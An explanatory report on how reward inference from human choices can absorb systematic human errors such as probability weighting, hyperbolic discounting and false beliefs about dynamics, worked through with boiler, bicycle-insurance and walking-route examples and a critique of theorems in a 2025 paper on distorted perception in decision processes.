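# How human errors in sequential decisions can give AI systems the wrong objective

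## Sequential choices, human biases and rewards learned from behaviour

Reward inference means estimating what a person wants from what the person does. Designers of AI systems use it when they can't write down an objective. They collect human choices, make an assumption about how wants lead to choices, and have the system search for the reward that best explains the choices under that assumption. The system then acts to maximize that reward. But people systematically misjudge odds and overlook consequences. If the assumption doesn't account for these errors, the inferred reward can include some of them, and the system will pursue them as if the person had wanted them.

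Economists and machine-learning researchers separately developed the idea of learning rewards from behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both lines of work in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They give the usual reason for learning rewards, which is that for many tasks, such as having a robot clean a table, nobody knows what reward to program. The largest real application they know of is in Google Maps. Researchers there fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery. Route quality improved by 16 to 24%.

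### A boiler as a decision problem

Both fields describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. For example, a homeowner has an old boiler that each year is in one of two states, working or broken. When it is working, the owner has two actions, paying $100 for a service or skipping it. The chance that the boiler is broken the following year is 5% after a service and 10% after a skipped one. When it is broken, the only action is a $4,000 repair, and the boiler works again the next year.

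That is a complete MDP, with states, actions, transition probabilities (the 5% and 10%) and rewards, which here are negative sums of money. "Markov" means the odds depend only on the present state and action, so how often the boiler broke down ten years ago makes no difference.

The horizon is the number of steps over which a decision-maker counts rewards. With a horizon of one year the owner should skip the service, because skipping is free and any breakdown falls outside the count. With a horizon of two years the answer flips. Skipping now brings a 10% chance of a $4,000 bill, an expected cost of $400. Servicing costs $100 plus a 5% chance of the same bill, $300 in all. (In the second and last year the owner skips either way.)

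A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and the value of a policy is the total reward that someone who follows it can expect. When the horizon has a fixed end, the best action can also depend on how many years remain, as it does here. Rawat and Rust avoid this by letting the horizon run forever and shrinking later rewards: a reward t steps away counts only γ^t as much, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a single action is then

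Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

where r is the immediate reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and V(s′) is the value of carrying on from there with the best policy. V(s), in turn, is the largest Q(s, a) among the available actions. Together these two statements make up the Bellman equation, which underlies nearly all work on MDPs. For the boiler with two years to go and no discounting, Q is −300 for servicing and −400 for skipping.

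### From choices back to rewards

Planning works out choices from a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, the form of reward inference that uses demonstrations, works out the reward from the choices. Suppose an observer knows the odds and the price of a service, but not how much the owner minds a breakdown, measured in dollars. Call that amount R. Servicing is better than skipping when 100 + 0.05R is smaller than 0.10R, or when R is above $2,000. If the owner looks two years ahead and has the odds right, then paying for the service implies that R is at least $2,000, and skipping it implies that R is less. Both inferences depend on that condition, which is part of what researchers call the human model, the learner's assumption about how a person's reward produces their choices.

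Nobody chooses with perfect consistency, and a single odd choice would wreck an inference that assumed it. The standard remedy is to treat people as noisily rational:

P(action) ∝ exp(β · value of the action)

The parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the best action. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. In the boiler example, with β at 0.01 per dollar, the $100 difference makes servicing about 2.7 times as likely as skipping, so the person services the boiler about 73% of the time. With β at 0.05, the ratio is close to 150 to 1. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this model the most common model of choice in machine learning and in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values. It is also called Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in statistical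 mechanics.

The same formula covers comparisons. Here the person demonstrates nothing and only says which of two options is better, for instance which of two robot movements or two chatbot answers. The probability of picking A over B becomes

P(A over B) = exp(β · R(A)) / (exp(β · R(A)) + exp(β · R(B)))

with R(A) now standing for the total reward of option A. The learner adjusts R until the formula assigns high probability to the answers that people gave. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widespread way of tuning chatbots, rests on this kind of assumption.

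The exponential is used partly for convenience, but there are also arguments for it. Of all the distributions that match certain constraints from observed behaviour, the exponential one adds the least further information. Economists derive the same formula differently, as Rawat and Rust show. In their models the person always picks the best action, but the reward includes small private shocks that the observer can't see. If the shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel distribution), the choices look noisily rational to the observer, even though the person makes no mistakes. The shocks average zero, so they make choices vary without pushing them in any one direction.

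A designer could also skip the reward and use imitation learning, or behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to pairs of states and actions without assuming that the actions were good. A system that copies an owner who skips services will skip services. But it has no estimate of how much the owner minds a breakdown, so it gives little guidance about a boiler with different odds of breaking down. A reward carries over to new situations. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it, so past behaviour alone gives little evidence of what a cut would do. Economists estimated what car buyers wanted under the high tax and then computed how the same buyers would behave under a lower one.

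A wrong reward can do more damage than a copied habit because the system optimises that reward even in situations that nobody demonstrated.

### Errors with a direction

Noisy rationality allows only for mistakes that scatter around the right answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from the optimum systematically. The boiler owner, for example, can make a systematic mistake without any noise.

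A learner can infer the wrong reward when a person has false dynamics beliefs, meaning false beliefs about how actions change the state. Such a person computes Q with their own probabilities instead of the true p. For example, an owner who thinks the chance of a breakdown is 10% with or without servicing will skip the service, however bad a breakdown would be. A learner that assumes the owner knows the correct odds will conclude that R is below $2,000, when it is actually $4,000.

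Limited planning depth leads to the same place. Planning depth is how many steps ahead a person actually looks, which can be fewer than the steps they care about. A person who looks k steps ahead acts on

Q_k(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · max Q_{k−1}(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next, and Q_1 is just the immediate reward. With k = 1 the owner sees a $100 bill on one side and nothing on the other. It's hard to blame people for stopping early. One round of the exact calculation takes a number of operations on the order of the number of actions times the square of the number of states. That makes eight for the boiler, and ten million for a problem with ten actions and a thousand states.

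Then there is procrastination. Under the discounting in the Bellman equation every extra day shrinks a reward by the same proportion, so a person who prefers the larger and later of two rewards today will still prefer it tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting replaces γ^d with

1 / (1 + k·d)

where d is the delay and k (no relation to the planning depth above) sets how steeply the person discounts. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the classic case: someone takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. With k = 1 per day the arithmetic bears this out. Today the comparison is 100 against 55; at a month's distance it is 3.23 against 3.44. When day 30 arrives, the person switches back to the $100.

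Such a person's choices over a whole sequence depend on self-knowledge. Evans and colleagues imagine two walkers who both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop overall. Alice takes the shortest path to the café, which leads past the shop, and gives in to temptation when she reaches it. Beth expects that she would do the same, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. They call Alice a naive planner and Beth a sophisticated one. A noisily rational model explains neither route well, because Alice's is inefficient whichever place she prefers and Beth's is longer than necessary. They also mention a daily smoker who wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very accurately and still be wrong about what the person values.

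The best-known formulas for misjudged risk come from prospect theory, the psychologists' account of how people choose between gambles. It has two parts. A value distortion u turns actual gains and losses into perceived ones, and a probability weighting w turns actual probabilities into the weights people give them. In Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, the typical estimates were

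u(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and u(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ), with δ = 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains

The exponent of 0.88 means that each further dollar counts a little less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, making a $100 loss weigh more than twice as much as a $100 gain. With δ = 0.69, the weighting function w turns a 5% chance of a loss into a weight of about 11%, and a 10% chance into 17%. It lowers moderate and high probabilities, turning 50% into 45% and 90% into 77%. The extra weight on small risks can make insurance attractive at a price above its expected payout.

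Tversky and Kahneman called this version cumulative, because w applies to the probability of doing at least so well or so badly rather than to each outcome separately. The change repaired a fault in the theory they had published in 1979, which could imply a preference for a stochastically dominated option. (One option dominates another if, for every outcome level, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level more likely.)

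Later papers use these parameters widely. They are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money for Tversky and Kahneman. The general shape was robust, with 22 of the 25 showing the whole predicted pattern of seeking risk for unlikely gains and likely losses and avoiding it for likely gains and unlikely losses. The exact values are less reliable. Tversky and Kahneman called the estimation problematic and put more weight on the qualitative pattern. They also claimed a reasonable fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. Below that, they wrote, people may greatly overweight a small probability or neglect it altogether, which makes the formula hard to apply to rare disasters.

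The qualitative findings have held up well. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated the choice problems of the 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The results replicated for 94% of the problems, though with somewhat weaker effects, and for 12 of the 13 contrasts between problems on which the theory rests. The study did not re-estimate the 1992 parameters, so it supports the direction of the biases much more than any particular value of δ.

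### Described and experienced risks

All of those participants were given the probabilities in writing, but most people who act in an MDP are not. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues contrast decisions from description, such as those based on a weather forecast or a medicine leaflet, with decisions from experience, such as whether to back up a hard drive or cross a busy street. People tend to give rare events too much weight when the odds are described to them, and too little when they learn the odds from experience.

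In the usual experiment, people choose between a box that pays $4 with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing, and a box that pays $3 for sure. Some people read a description of these payoffs and probabilities. Others are told nothing about them and draw from each box as often as they like before making one choice that counts. Most of those who read the description take the sure $3, while most of those who sample choose the $4 box, as if the 20% chance of getting nothing hardly mattered.

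In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 participants in experiments of this type. They found a robust gap whose size depends on the problem. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* reports an average gap of 18.7 percentage points when one option is risky and the other safe, and 7 points when both are risky. For probabilities of 5% and lower, the average is 13.3 points.

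Fox and Hadar attribute the gap between choices from description and choices from experience to sampling error rather than psychology, an objection that Barron and Ursino (2013) set out in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. Someone who draws ten times from a box with a 5% event has a 60% chance of never seeing it, and it isn't odd to ignore an outcome one has never seen. Wulff and colleagues found that the objection is largely right, since reliance on small samples was the biggest single cause of the gap. But the gap persisted when they nearly eliminated sampling error, so something else contributes. The gap also doesn't depend on rarity alone. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, Ludvig and Spetch (2011) gave people risky options with two equally likely outcomes. Those who learned from experience took more risks for gains than for losses, the reverse of the usual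 pattern for described gambles.

A designer who builds prospect theory's 1992 weighting function into the human model to improve reward inference could correct for bias in the wrong direction if the people in the data learned their risks from experience. The learner would assume that these people overweight rare events when they actually underweight them.

### What counts as an error

For the purposes of reward inference, an error is a departure from what the person would choose if they thought enough and correctly perceived the probabilities, rewards and dynamics. The standard is the person's own considered choice, so unusual tastes are not errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar idea called resource rationality, which treats many apparent biases as a sensible use of limited mental effort. On this approach, a person's preferences correspond to how they would act if they were more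 thoughtful and better informed, and a choice made after long deliberation is stronger evidence of those preferences than a hasty one.

The standard is hard to apply, most obviously to loss aversion. The factor of 2.25 may distort what a loss will be like, and the person would drop it on reflection. Or people may simply mind losing things, in which case a system that "corrects" for loss aversion overrides a real preference. Probability weighting looks more like a mistake, yet the students in 1992 weighted the probabilities unevenly with the correct figures on the screen in front of them. With hyperbolic discounting, it isn't clear whether the considered choice that should count is the one the person makes a month ahead or the one they make at the shop door.

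"Enough thought" is no easier to define. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, find that the field has no unified definition of a rational agent. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, while a boundedly optimal agent does as well as possible with the computing power it has. A busy owner who skips the service unless the boiler makes a noise is not perfectly rational but may well be boundedly optimal.

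Researchers also disagree about how good human judgement is. Some research programmes found people to be decent intuitive statisticians. The heuristics-and-biases programme, to which prospect theory's founders belonged, concluded that people lack the mental procedures needed for many judgements. Lejarraga and Hertwig reviewed the experimental methods and suggest that the findings may conflict because later experiments largely removed the chance to learn. If so, some textbook biases partly reflect how psychologists posed the questions.

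Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a more basic question about whether a considered choice always exists. They give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may never be able to rank the two options, even with more information and thought. They also argue that rational people need not maximise expected utility, so failing to do so does not by itself prove an error.

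Some cases are still clear. The owner who believed that servicing did nothing, and who books a service after seeing the breakdown figures, had made an error by nearly any definition. An owner who sees the figures, follows the arithmetic and still refuses is much harder to classify.

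## How a misjudged risk ends up in a learned reward

Buying insurance is a simple example of how a person's choice can shape a system's objective. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who has a 1% risk of losing 1,000 and can insure against it for 15. As an MDP, the problem has two actions, paying and not paying, and three possible end states: 15 poorer, 1,000 poorer, or no poorer. Not paying costs 10 on average, so someone who only wants to keep as much money as possible should decline, but people often pay.

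Suppose a thief may steal a cyclist's $1,000 bicycle this year, and the insurer would replace it. The figures for this cyclist are this report's own calculations, using Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters.

Paying: u(−15) = −2.25 · 15^0.88 ≈ −24.4

Not paying: w(0.01) · u(−1,000) ≈ 0.0397 · (−982) ≈ −39.0

She buys, because −24.4 is better than −39.0. She would buy at any premium up to about $25.50, where the two values are equal.

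She overpays because the weighting function turns 1% into roughly 4%. Loss aversion plays no part, since both options are losses and the factor of 2.25 multiplies both. The exponent of 0.88 makes the insurance less attractive, because losing $1,000 feels only about 40 times as bad as losing $15, though it is 67 times as much money. With that exponent, she would pay at most about $5 if she weighted the 1% chance correctly.

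A 1% risk is outside the range where Tversky and Kahneman thought their formula fitted well, and the formula fits their own data only loosely there. Their median participant treated a 1% risk of losing $200 as equal to a sure loss of $3, and a 1% risk of losing $400 as equal to a sure loss of $14, which are 1.5 and 3.5 times the expected losses. The formula gives about 2.55 times the expected loss for any amount, so the cyclist's $25.50 is a mid-range estimate. The argument depends only on people treating the risk as worse than its expected loss, as the median participant did in both cases.

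### Three learners

Suppose a system will buy insurance for her. It has a long record of policies that she accepted or declined at different prices, all for a 1% risk of theft. It is given this risk, but not what the bicycle is worth to her.

One way to build it is to copy her choices. A system built this way buys whenever the premium is below $25.50, so it overpays by up to $15.50 a year, just as she does.

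Another way is to infer a reward by assuming that she chooses rationally. If she buys a policy at $15, this learner infers that the bicycle is worth at least $1,500 to her, because 1% of any lower value would be less than the price. After observing her stop at $25.50, it infers a value of about $2,550. This learner behaves just like the copier on policies for a 1% risk, so a designer can't tell them apart by testing them on those policies.

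Then she moves to a city where the risk of theft is 20%, so the expected loss is now $200. She would pay up to about $214, because the weighting function raises 20% only to about 26% and the exponent offsets most of that. The learner multiplies 20% by $2,550 and pays up to about $510. If an insurer charges $400, she would refuse the policy, but the learner would buy it on her behalf and spend $200 more than the expected loss.

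| Risk of theft | Expected loss | Most the cyclist would pay | Most the learner that assumes rationality would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 | $25.50 | $25.50 |
| 5% | $50 | $83 | $128 |
| 20% | $200 | $214 | $510 |
| 50% | $500 | $408 | $1,275 |

She greatly overestimates rare risks in proportion to their size, judges risks around 20% almost correctly, and underestimates likelier ones. The learner cannot represent this pattern of error, so it infers that she places a high value on the bicycle and applies that value at every probability. Once the risk exceeds about 39%, it will pay more for a year's insurance than a new bicycle costs. In the new city, the learned objective therefore leads to worse decisions than the behaviour it was learned from.

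Copying isn't safe in the new city either. The copier has never seen the cyclist face a 20% risk, and if it keeps its old limit of $25.50, it will turn down a $100 policy that would save her $100 on average. A few of her choices in the new city would supply the missing data. An inferred reward can already be applied at the new risk, but its errors can cost more there. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, point out that some environments have dynamics that amplify small disagreements between the learned reward and the true one. The learner's error about the bicycle's value is $1,550 in both cities. That error can cost the cyclist $1,550 times the risk of theft, which is $15.50 in the old city and $310 in the new one.

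More encouragingly, Hong and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so a better model of people gives a tighter guarantee. The main assumption is, roughly, that if raising a reward has made an option less attractive to a person, raising it further won't make the option more attractive again. Without that assumption, they can construct artificial cases in which a tiny error in the model produces a huge error in the reward. The guarantee doesn't limit how badly a system acting on the inferred reward can perform, because some environments amplify errors. It is also of little use to a learner whose model of the cyclist is wrong by a factor of two and a half.

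A third system could use the correct human model, which includes the functions u and w. It calculates that a bicycle worth $1,000 would produce a limit of $25.50 and treats both distortions as errors, so it pays up to $10 in the old city and up to $200 in the new one. It is the only one of the three systems that does better than the cyclist.

However, the learner has to get the whole model of her choices right. A learner that corrects for how she weights the risk but assumes that every dollar counts equally will divide $25.50 by 0.0397 and value the bicycle at about $640. In the new city, it will pay at most about $130 for a policy and reject policies that are good value. A learner that gets the direction of the bias wrong does worse than one that assumes no bias. If it assumes she treats a 1% risk as 0.5%, it will value the bicycle at $5,100.

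That last mistake is easy to make, and not only about people who learned their risks from experience. The formal definition of probability distortion that Lee and colleagues adopt makes everyone underweight rare losses, but their insurance example requires people to overweight them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming*, warn that choosing a particular model of human error is a big assumption and can lead to arbitrarily bad performance if the model is wrong.

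### Why more data does not remove the error

Real people are less consistent than this cyclist. Suppose she buys half the time at $25.50, more often when the price is lower and less often when it is higher. The noisily rational formula then says

P(buy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (0.01 · L − premium)))

where L is what the bicycle is worth to her. The learner can adjust both L and β. L sets the price at which she buys half the time, and β sets how quickly her purchases fall off around that price. No value of β moves the halfway point, so the best fit is L = $2,550 however noisy she is.

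The learner could infer the correct L of $1,000 only if it treated her frequent purchases at $15 and $20 as slips. Slips that common require a low β, and with a low β she would also decline many policies at $5 and buy many at $50. If she rarely does either, the data rule this explanation out.

Further observations make the learner's wrong estimate more precise without correcting it. With β at 0.2 per dollar, a hundred choices at prices near her limit give an estimate of $2,550 with a standard error of about $100. Ten thousand choices cut the standard error to about $10.

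Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit such models, picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that when the assumed model is wrong, the estimate still settles on a definite value as data accumulate, but this may not be the true value of the quantity the researcher wants. According to lecture notes from Stanford, it is the value whose predicted distribution is closest to the actual distribution of the data, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Collecting more data therefore doesn't remove any error caused by assuming the wrong model.

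In an essay on reward inference with a wrong human model, Steinhardt and Evans simulate a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task, cares about it, and puts it off until the last day. The learner assumes the person chooses optimally, apart from an unknown amount of noise. After the person has waited six days, it assigns a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person finally does the work, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns to about where it started. A second learner, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, never assigns a high probability to the person not caring.

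A model can also predict a person's behavior well while being wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring work will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal but a few small mistakes about how the work leads to it could easily predict fewer days correctly.

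### A safe shortcut

The cyclist misjudged the size of a risk. People can also believe in a risk that doesn't exist, which is a false belief about dynamics. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang) gives the example of users who avoid a safe shortcut because they think it is dangerous. The learner may take this as a preference for longer paths. The paper traces the problem to the learner's assumption that people's beliefs about dynamics are correct. It also reports an experiment with 211 people on how these beliefs affect feedback.

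In an invented example, a walker can take a 10-minute shortcut or a 15-minute detour, and she dislikes every minute of walking equally. She believes the shortcut carries a 10% chance of a fall, though in fact nobody ever falls there. A fall would be as bad as 100 minutes of walking, so she counts the shortcut as 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20 minutes and takes the detour.

If a learner assumes she knows that both routes are safe, and its reward can depend only on length, it must infer from her regular choice of the longer route that she likes walking. Allowing for random mistakes doesn't change this. However low β is, the noisily rational formula never gives someone who dislikes walking more than a 50% chance of taking the detour, so if she takes it nine times out of ten, the learned reward will have the wrong sign. A system that guides her by that reward will choose the longest route in every town,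 and if there is no deadline, its best policy is never to arrive. A system that copied her choices would only repeat the five-minute detour in the place where she made it.

With more features to choose from, the learner may explain her error in a less harmful way, such as by inferring that she dislikes that particular alley. Gong (2022), in *What Do You Want Me To Do?*, describes a waterproof delivery robot on a university campus. A user who thinks rain will damage the robot wants it to take covered routes when it rains. The robot may learn that covered routes are better in themselves and keep to them even in sunshine. Gong proposes estimating the person's beliefs together with the reward, and reports that preferences learned from biased feedback can otherwise be completely opposite to the true ones.

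An action is hard to interpret when it has several possible explanations. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. The person may falsely believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about what the person values.

### Dread or misjudgement

The cyclist may be judging the 1% risk correctly and be so attached to her bicycle that keeping it is worth $2,550 to her. In that case, the learner that assumes rationality is right and the one that corrects for probability weighting is wrong. Owain Evans raised the same kind of doubt in an interview with Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, about someone who promises to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute party. It is unclear whether this person is biased or values living for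 the moment. Evans thinks telling the two apart is difficult or even impossible in general. Seeing a few more choices would help a good deal in the cyclist's case, though.

The most useful ones vary the risk and keep the loss the same. If she dreads losing the bicycle, the amount she will pay rises in proportion to the risk, to $510 at 20% and $1,275 at 50%. If she misjudges probabilities, she will pay only about $214 at 20% and $408 at 50%. Tversky and Kahneman's participants looked much more like the second kind of person. The median participant treated a 1% risk of losing $400 as equal to a sure loss of $14, which is 3.5 times the expected loss, and a 99% risk as equal to a sure loss of $380, which is slightly less than the expected loss. Someone who simply found the loss 3.5 times as bad as its dollar amount would have paid nearly $1,390 to escape the 99% risk.

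A choice that involves no probability can also help distinguish attachment to the bicycle from a misjudged risk. If a thief has already taken the bicycle, a cyclist who was attached to it should be willing to pay up to $2,550 to get it back, while one who misjudged the risk should be willing to pay no more than $1,000.

A third possibility, which these questions can miss, is that she weighs the risk correctly, values the bicycle at $1,000, and gladly pays $15.50 a year not to have to think about thieves. She would then pay $25.50 when the risk is 1% and $215.50 when it is 20%, almost exactly what the misjudging cyclist would pay. She would also pay no more than $1,000 to get a stolen bicycle back. To tell the two cyclists apart, we can offer them insurance for $450 when the risk is 50%. The one who pays for peace of mind will buy it, and the one who misjudges probabilities will turn it down.

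## Theory on horizon length and the number of states

The cyclist example comes from *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, which Lee and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They also prove that distorted perception leaves a person's best policy unchanged if there is only one step or only two states, but can change it once there are three states and two steps. They suggest that a short decision horizon may reduce the influence of human irrationality, and conclude that the gap between the policy a person thinks best and the one that is best grows with the number of states or steps.

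The theorems are not enough to justify collecting only short, simple choices to keep errors out of the data. They hold under narrower conditions than their wording suggests, and none of them is about a learned reward.

Each theorem compares two MDPs with the same states and actions. One has the true rewards and transition probabilities. In the other, which Lee and colleagues call the distorted MDP, the value distortion u changes the rewards and the probability weighting w changes the transition probabilities. The person plans perfectly in the distorted MDP, so the theorems don't cover procrastination or limited planning depth.

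### One step

With a horizon of one, the person takes one action and receives its reward. The best action has the largest R, while the action that looks best to the person has the largest u(R). If u is increasing, a larger reward also looks larger, so these are the same action, which proves Theorem 1. The weighting function w has no effect because no chance event follows the choice.

Lee and colleagues' wording leaves a small gap because they only require that u never decreases, which allows it to be flat in places. Someone to whom all losses of $10,000 or more feel equally ruinous would be indifferent between losing $10,000 and losing $50,000, and might choose the larger loss. Tversky and Kahneman's curve always rises, so it doesn't have this problem.

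The bigger problem is that a single decision isn't always "one step". Theorem 1 doesn't cover buying insurance, because the chance of theft comes between the decision and its result. Lee and colleagues describe the purchase as a two-step MDP, yet they also use it to explain Theorem 1, pointing out that u preserves the order of losing nothing, losing 15 and losing 1,000. They are right about the order, but it doesn't settle the cyclist's choice, since declining the policy is a gamble between losing nothing and losing 1,000. The theorem also excludes a bet that pays out within a second, though it could cover a choice between two guaranteed pensions 30 years away.

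Theorem 1 also compares the person with an ideal chooser who has the same horizon. The boiler owner with a one-year horizon and a perfectly rational owner with that horizon both skip the service. Over two years, both end up $100 worse off on average than an owner who pays for it.

### Two states

For Theorem 2, call the better state G and the worse one B, and let V(G) and V(B) be the values of carrying on from each. If no reward arrives on the way, an action that leads to G with probability p is worth

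V(B) + p · (V(G) − V(B))

and the best action is the one with the largest p. The person replaces p with a perceived probability and both values with perceived values. But the perceived probability still rises with p, so as long as she agrees that G is better than B, she picks the same action.

We can show that she does agree by working backwards. At the last step no randomness remains, so Theorem 1 applies and the true and perceived values rank the two states in the same order. She therefore picks the right action in each state one step earlier. A state's value at that earlier step depends only on the best p available there, so she also ranks the two states correctly at that step. The same reasoning extends back to the first step for a horizon of any length.

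This proof works only if the perceived probabilities of the two states add up to one, as they do in the 1992 version of prospect theory. Lee and colleagues' notation for the distorted MDP looks like it weights each state separately, as in the 1979 version. With separate weighting, the person would treat two 50% chances as about 45% each. An even chance of losing $10 or $11 would then count as a loss of about $9.50, and she would prefer it to a sure loss of $10.

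The theorem also requires every reward before the last step to be zero, an assumption that matters a great deal. Lee and colleagues use it in the proof but don't include it in the theorem. They attribute it to an earlier section, but the section number failed to print.

### Three states

In Theorem 3, Lee and colleagues prove that with three states and two steps, some combination of rewards and transition probabilities makes the two best policies differ, even if the person perceives rewards accurately. They argue by contradiction, assuming that the policies agree whatever the rewards and deriving an equation for w whose only solution is w(p) = p, which means no distortion.

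A direct proof is shorter. If a person perceives any probability p of a loss L as a different probability w(p), she can be given a choice between risking L and accepting a sure loss between p · L and w(p) · L. She will prefer the option with the larger expected loss, because she judges the risk by w(p) instead of p. The three end states are losing nothing, losing the sure amount and losing L.

The insurance example already has this form. The premium of 15 lies between the true expected loss of 10 and the perceived one of 39.70, so she buys when she should decline. The proof also works for someone who treats a 1% risk as 0.4%. That person perceives an expected loss of 4 and turns down a policy that costs 5, although the true expected loss is 10.

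### Why two outcomes are safe and three are not

The three theorems have a common explanation in stochastic dominance. List the possible outcomes from worst to best as o₁, o₂ and so on, with zero among them. The value that cumulative prospect theory assigns to an option can then be written as

u(o₁) + Σ [u(oᵢ) − u(oᵢ₋₁)] · D(chance of getting at least oᵢ)

with the sum starting at i = 2. D is the perceived version of each chance. For gains it is w of that chance, and for losses it is one minus w of the chance of doing worse. Every difference in square brackets is positive, and D never falls when the true chance rises. So if one option gives at least as good a chance as another of reaching every level, it also gets at least as high a value. The exact shapes of u and w make no difference, provided both are increasing.

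Theorem 1 follows because a larger sure reward dominates a smaller one. Two gambles over the same two outcomes differ only in the chance of the better outcome, so one dominates the other unless they are identical. Applying this argument one step at a time gives Theorem 2.

With three outcomes, there are two probabilities to compare, and they can favor different options. Buying insurance raises the cyclist's chance of losing at most $15 from 99% to 100%, but lowers her chance of losing nothing from 99% to 0%. Neither option dominates, so her decision depends on how much weight she gives each difference, which w represents.

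Misjudging the odds doesn't always change a person's choice, even when there are three or ten possible outcomes. For example, if two bicycle locks cost the same and one makes every size of loss less likely, a cyclist will choose that one however badly she misjudges the odds.

### The insurance decision with two states

We now drop the assumption that nothing happens before the last step. Suppose a person is in one of two states, safe or ruined, and starts safe. At the first step she can pay 15 for protection, which guarantees she stays safe, or pay nothing and run a 1% risk of ruin. At the second step she loses 1,000 if she is ruined and nothing if she is safe.

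Protection: −15

No protection, true odds: 0.01 · (−1,000) = −10

No protection, perceived odds: 0.0397 · (−1,000) ≈ −39.7

Her best policy is to go without protection, but paying for it looks best to her. She still pays if Tversky and Kahneman's value distortion is added, because she then values paying at −24.4 and going without at −39.0. This MDP has two states, and distorted perception changes which policy looks best to her, so Theorem 2 as printed is false.

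Lee and colleagues describe this same decision with three states. They make "15 poorer" a state of its own, while the version above treats the 15 as a payment along the way. The number of states depends on how someone writes the problem down, but the person can end up losing the same three total amounts (0, 15 or 1,000) in both versions. Merging states to simplify the model therefore doesn't make the person's decision any easier.

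The boiler also has two states. A service reduces the risk of a $4,000 repair from 10% to 5%, so with two years to go it is worth $200. Someone who weights these risks as 17% and 11% will think it is worth about $235. She still makes the right choice at the original price of $100, but at $220 she buys a service that is worth only $200.

The assumption that reward is zero before the last step rules out all decisions to accept a loss now to avoid a possible loss later. Such decisions are one of the most common reasons to plan ahead.

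### What the safe choices leave undetermined

If a designer accepts all of these conditions and collects only choices between sure outcomes, or choices in which one option dominates, the distortions u and w cause no mistakes in the data. A learner can then correctly assume rationality, but it may still learn too little to be useful.

Everyone whose u and w are increasing chooses the dominating option, so the choice shows the order of the rewards but not their sizes. A cyclist who would rather lose $15 than her bicycle makes the same choice whether the bicycle is worth $16 or $1 million to her. In a two-state problem that meets the conditions of Theorem 2, the data show only which state the person prefers.

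A system that buys insurance also needs to know how much the bicycle is worth to her. At a 1% risk and a price of $15, the right decision depends on whether it is worth more than $1,500. She could reveal this by choosing between a sure loss and a gamble, but neither option dominates the other, so w can affect her choice. When people choose without noise among gambles over a fixed set of outcomes, the choices that reveal how much more they value one outcome than another are exactly the ones that misjudged probabilities can distort.

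Random mistakes provide some information about magnitudes. Under the noisily rational model, people slip less often when more is at stake, so the frequency of slips indicates how much the options differ in value. Suppose the cyclist chooses to lose nothing rather than $15 about 73% of the time, and that her slips depend on perceived losses. The model then implies that she will choose to lose $1,000 rather than $15 about once in 10^17 attempts. No dataset will contain that slip, so a learner can't use her slips to distinguish a loss of $1,000 from a much larger one.

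The learner could instead use a series of closer comparisons, such as $15 against $20 and $20 against $30. But these measure perceived losses, and the exponent of 0.88 shrinks large losses relative to small ones. If the learner counts the $15 loss as $15, it will count the $1,000 loss as about $604 and pay at most about $6 for insurance that is worth $10. The learned reward therefore includes the value distortion, even though every choice had one step and no chance event.

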